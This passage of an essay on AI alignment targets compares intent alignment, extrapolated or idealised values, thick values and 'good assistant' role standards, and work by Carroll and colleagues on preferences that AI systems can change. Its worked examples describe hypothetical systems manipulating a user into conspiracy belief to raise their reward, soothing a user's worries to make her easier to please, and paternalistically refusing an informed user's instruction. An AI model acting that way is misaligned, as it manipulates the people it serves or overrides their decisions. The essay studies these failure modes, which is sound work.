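People can become better informed in more than one way. Imagine a mother from a strict religious community who asks for help teaching her children its beliefs. She would leave the community after five years at a secular university, but after five years with the community's best scholars she would stay, with better reasons than before. Both versions would know more than she does now but want opposite things for her children.

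Yudkowsky's theory counts this as spread, so the AI should leave the mother's options open. That works for a system that can wait, but she wants help this week, and if the AI says nothing, it still makes a choice that affects her children.

*On the limits of idealized values* identifies this indeterminacy as one of three problems with the view that people should value what idealised versions of themselves would value. Another is circularity. Yudkowsky wants an AI to extrapolate people's wishes in the way they would wish, so it needs some of those wishes before it can choose how to find them. The third is that the view can encourage people to wait passively for a hypothetical self to reveal their values, when they partly make those values by choosing. The essay concludes that the idealised self is ill-suited to be an authoritative standard, though people can be wrong about how to get what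 they already value.

Some philosophers ask why we should idealise a person's wishes at all. Charging a watch's battery makes the watch more accurate because the time doesn't depend on the watch. But if a person's wishes are what make things good for them, it is unclear what improved wishes would be more accurate about. Fred's diamond suggests a partial answer. Fred wanted the diamond, not a particular box, so his own aim gives us a reason to correct his belief about the boxes. That reason is much weaker when the correction would replace his aims.

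The other main worry is paternalism. A system can overrule people based on its estimate of what they would "really" want. Yudkowsky raises this danger himself. He argues that in everyday life, people should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily agree to, because people extrapolate badly and enjoy meddling. A friend who has heard the argument and still disagrees, he says, should have the final say.

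But Yudkowsky doesn't apply the rule to a genie. If a genie explained that Fred's wish would kill him and then granted it anyway, Yudkowsky would see little moral difference between that and shooting Fred. "Different precautions apply," he writes. A capable AI is much more like the genie than the friend, so people would have the least protection against paternalism from the systems most able to overrule them. The exception might be justified if the AI really could extrapolate better than a friend. However, Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that observing Fred would never be enough to show that the AI had separated his mistakes from his aims.

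### What a ranking leaves out

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would stop using preferences as the target, even well-informed ones. A preference only ranks one option above another. Concepts such as honesty, health and beauty also describe how an option is better. Philosophers call these concepts "thick" because they both describe and evaluate. If we know that a woman rejected a flattering reference because it was dishonest, we can guess what she would think of a flattering obituary, which would be much harder if we knew only that she ranked one reference above another.

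Their second objection is that people can't always measure their values on one scale. In their example, a person can stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty, or emigrate to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option without finding them equally good. A utility function, which gives each option a number u, can't represent this:

1. If she prefers neither, then u(stay) = u(go).
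2. She would rather emigrate with an extra £10 than without it, so u(go + £10) > u(go).
3. It follows that u(go + £10) > u(stay), so the extra £10 should settle the matter.

If she is just as torn after the offer of £10, no utility function fits her preferences. A defender of utility functions could reply that she has a preference but hasn't discovered it yet. Her choices could hardly refute this, because she will eventually choose one option or the other. But an assistant that assumed she had a hidden preference might steer her towards its best guess even though she had none.

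Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a single score for narrow tasks such as buying groceries and planning travel, where people are usually willing to trade cost against comfort. On their view, a reward model for flights to Lisbon would be fine if it had learned the right trade-off. They are concerned about using a single score for general assistants that help someone over many years and in many parts of life.

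### The standards of a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning such an assistant with the ideal of a good assistant. A good assistant doesn't assume that it knows what someone wants. When a choice is hard, it helps the person understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It recognises that a person's values can matter more than their latest request, and lets those values develop without manipulating them. It also respects other people, so it would refuse to find the former partner's address whether or not the man would regret asking.

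They argue that RLHF already works a little like this. When annotators judge which answer is more helpful or less harmful, they are usually applying a standard rather than reporting which answer they would enjoy, so their choices are data for learning that standard.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected by an AI system to negotiate its standards. Suppose most users say they would enjoy a model that could produce copyrighted stories. Adding up their preferences would favour building it, but a negotiated rule might give the copyright holders a veto. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect people to agree on such rules more easily than on a ranking of every possible outcome. That seems plausible for rules against obvious harm, but it is less clear that the negotiation would be fair when a few companies own the systems.

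### Richer models of value

A standard also has to take a form that a machine can use. Edelman and colleagues, including Zhi-Xuan and Gabriel, argue that plain text is too loose. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, a model told to "be helpful" could follow that instruction by supplying them, by refusing so that the student learns, or by explaining the ideas without giving the answers.

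In 2025 they proposed building "thick models of value", which specify what can count as a value and how values relate but leave people to fill in the content. They compare this to grammar, which determines what a sentence can look like but not what anyone says. Such a model could record that someone cares about health so they can be there for their children. It could also treat one value as an improvement on two others. If honesty and tact conflict, for example, respect for the other person may explain when each should take priority.

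One existing method uses a language model to interview people about difficult cases, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The model asks what people would consider when choosing a reply, such as whether it was kind or supportive, and keeps only the considerations they value at least partly for their own sake. Asking people to rank two pieces of advice or write down a principle would probably produce the usual political division and slogans.

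This may well reveal agreement that a ranking would hide. But people who all want a compassionate reply can still disagree about what compassion requires, and the model still has to give the girl a specific reply. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that work on thick models is still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on value alignment for *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* and found that 79% neither defined nor described values. Of these papers, 82% used preferences in place of values, and 91% didn't specify whose values.

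The sample probably overrepresents papers that rely on preferences, because Smart and colleagues collected papers that cited at least one of four well-known works, three of which have human preferences or human feedback in their titles. The papers also date from 2024 or earlier. Some of the classifications are unreliable. The team reports that 53% of papers treated values as unchanging, but pairs of readers agreed on that question only 51% of the time. The finding about whether papers relied on preferences or principles is more reliable, with 85.5% agreement. Failing to define values isn't always a fault, since a paper about a training algorithm may not need a theory of what people care about.

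### Values still have to be learned

An obvious objection is that machines would have to learn roles and values from the same fallible people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves suggest training assistants on human judgments of good assistance. The three psychiatrists were judging by the standards of a role, yet two disagreed about whether a good response had to remind users they were talking to an AI. People interviewed about their values may also give the answer that sounds best, or be sincerely mistaken about themselves, like a man who wrongly believes he is a patient father.

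Defenders can say that stated standards make the evidence more useful, even if it is no more accurate. When two annotators give different scores, a developer can't tell why. If the annotators state the standards they applied, others can see whether they disagree about the facts, the meaning of a word, or what matters. Standards are also public, so people can challenge a bad one before a model learns it. This is an advantage, but the assistant still needs an assumption about which of a person's words and actions to trust.

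### Aims that change

So far, each target has assumed that there is a settled person to serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, which Micah Carroll wrote in 2024 with Russell and three others, drops this assumption. In an assistance game, the person's preferences θ stay fixed. Here θ can change, and the machine's actions can change it. The value of a series of events is still a sum of rewards:

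Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ)

But the person now has several values of θ over time, and somebody must choose which to put in the formula.

In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories that would turn him into a believer. He currently rates each showing at −100, but as a believer he would rate it at +100. Suppose leaving him alone is worth 0.

- If Bob's current preferences count at each moment, showing him the material three times scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. The system therefore converts him.
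- If his later preferences count, a single showing is enough, because the Bob who results from it approves.
- If his earlier preferences count, the system leaves him alone. But if he was already a believer when it met him, it keeps him one, and draws him back whenever he starts to doubt.

We can't tell from the numbers which changes are bad. The calculation could be identical if the conspiracy theories were replaced with piano lessons that a reluctant child would come to love. A rule that protects Bob from the conspiracy theories would also keep the child from the piano lessons.

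Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules and find a fault in each:

| Whose preferences count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The system makes the person easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Any manipulation is fine if the final self approves |
| The person's at the start | The system resists a genuine change of mind |
| Those the person would have had at each moment without the system | The system can't help them improve on that path, and may still influence them badly |
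| The person's at each moment, but the system must not alter how they develop | Good influence is ruled out, and often the only option left is to do nothing |
| The person's now, looking only one step ahead | The system uses quick tricks such as clickbait and is less capable |
| One chosen set, such as informed preferences | Somebody has to choose the set, and serving it may push the person away from it |
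| All the preferences the person could come to have, each of which must find the result no worse than having no system | Often the only option left is to do nothing |

The third rule is close to Russell's earlier advice that a machine should serve a person's original preferences, so that it gains nothing by changing them. The 2024 paper shows that this isn't always enough. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate it once he became one. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry, and so change his preferences without aiming to. It would then keep him there, although he would by then rate every day of it at −10.

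Making the system look less far ahead doesn't solve the problem either. It stops the system from making long-term plans to change someone, but it also makes the system miss long-term harms. Clickbait, for example, gets clicks immediately and only later erodes a user's trust. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one reason YouTube explored systems that look further ahead.

These cases are invented and use convenient numbers, so they prove that each rule can fail but don't show how often it would fail with real people. They also assume that the system knows all of a person's present and possible preferences. This makes the result more troubling, because the difficulty remains even with perfect knowledge. But the model's reward functions can't directly rate a change from one set of preferences to another, which is something people care about. The model therefore can't represent Bob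 objecting to a machine converting him while being willing to let a friend persuade him.

Intentions may help in cases this model can't resolve. In another of the paper's examples, Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. If we treat these requests only as preferences, they are two rankings from different days. On Bratman's account of intention, the first request was a plan meant to settle later choices, so the assistant has a special reason to honor it. Alice is still entitled to revise her plans, so the assistant could ask whether she is dropping the rule or just making an exception tonight.

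Her plan also shows why it would be wrong for an assistant to calm her worries about her health to make her easier to satisfy. She might end up content, but she had asked for help with the opposite. Plans don't cover everything, though, since the child at the piano had never planned to love it.

Carroll and colleagues doubt that any one rule will be best in every case, but they are cautiously optimistic. People often help their friends in ways that both find acceptable, without a theory of changing selves, and an assistant might learn to do the same.

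### Where the targets lead to different actions

On each of these positions, a request or a rating is evidence of something else, and a system has reason to admit uncertainty. Christiano and Yudkowsky also agree about priorities. Yudkowsky thought it was easier to choose something good for an AI to do than to design a framework for its goals that wouldn't automatically wipe out humanity. He warned that without a technical solution, the designer's wishes would make no difference to the outcome.

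In ordinary cases, they mostly lead an assistant to do the same thing. Under all of them, the woman should get to her sister's wedding rested, and Fred should have the diamond. The table shows roughly where they diverge, treating the user as the operator.

| Case | Try to do what the user wants | Do what the user would want if better informed | Act as a good assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man wants the address of a former partner who is hiding from him | Look for it | Refuse if he would come to repudiate the request | Refuse |
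| Alice asks for fast food after banning it | Find out which request she wants to stand | Depends on what a better-informed Alice would choose | Remind her of the ban and let her decide |
| A woman is torn between freedom and security | Help with whichever she chooses | Recommend one if her better-informed selves would agree | Explain both and recommend neither |

The retired man with the restaurant is a harder case. Suppose he has listened to every warning, understands that he will probably lose his pension, and still tells the assistant to transfer the money. An intent-aligned assistant would transfer it, and a good assistant probably would too, out of respect for his right to decide. A system that followed his extrapolated wishes might refuse if it was confident he would regret the investment.
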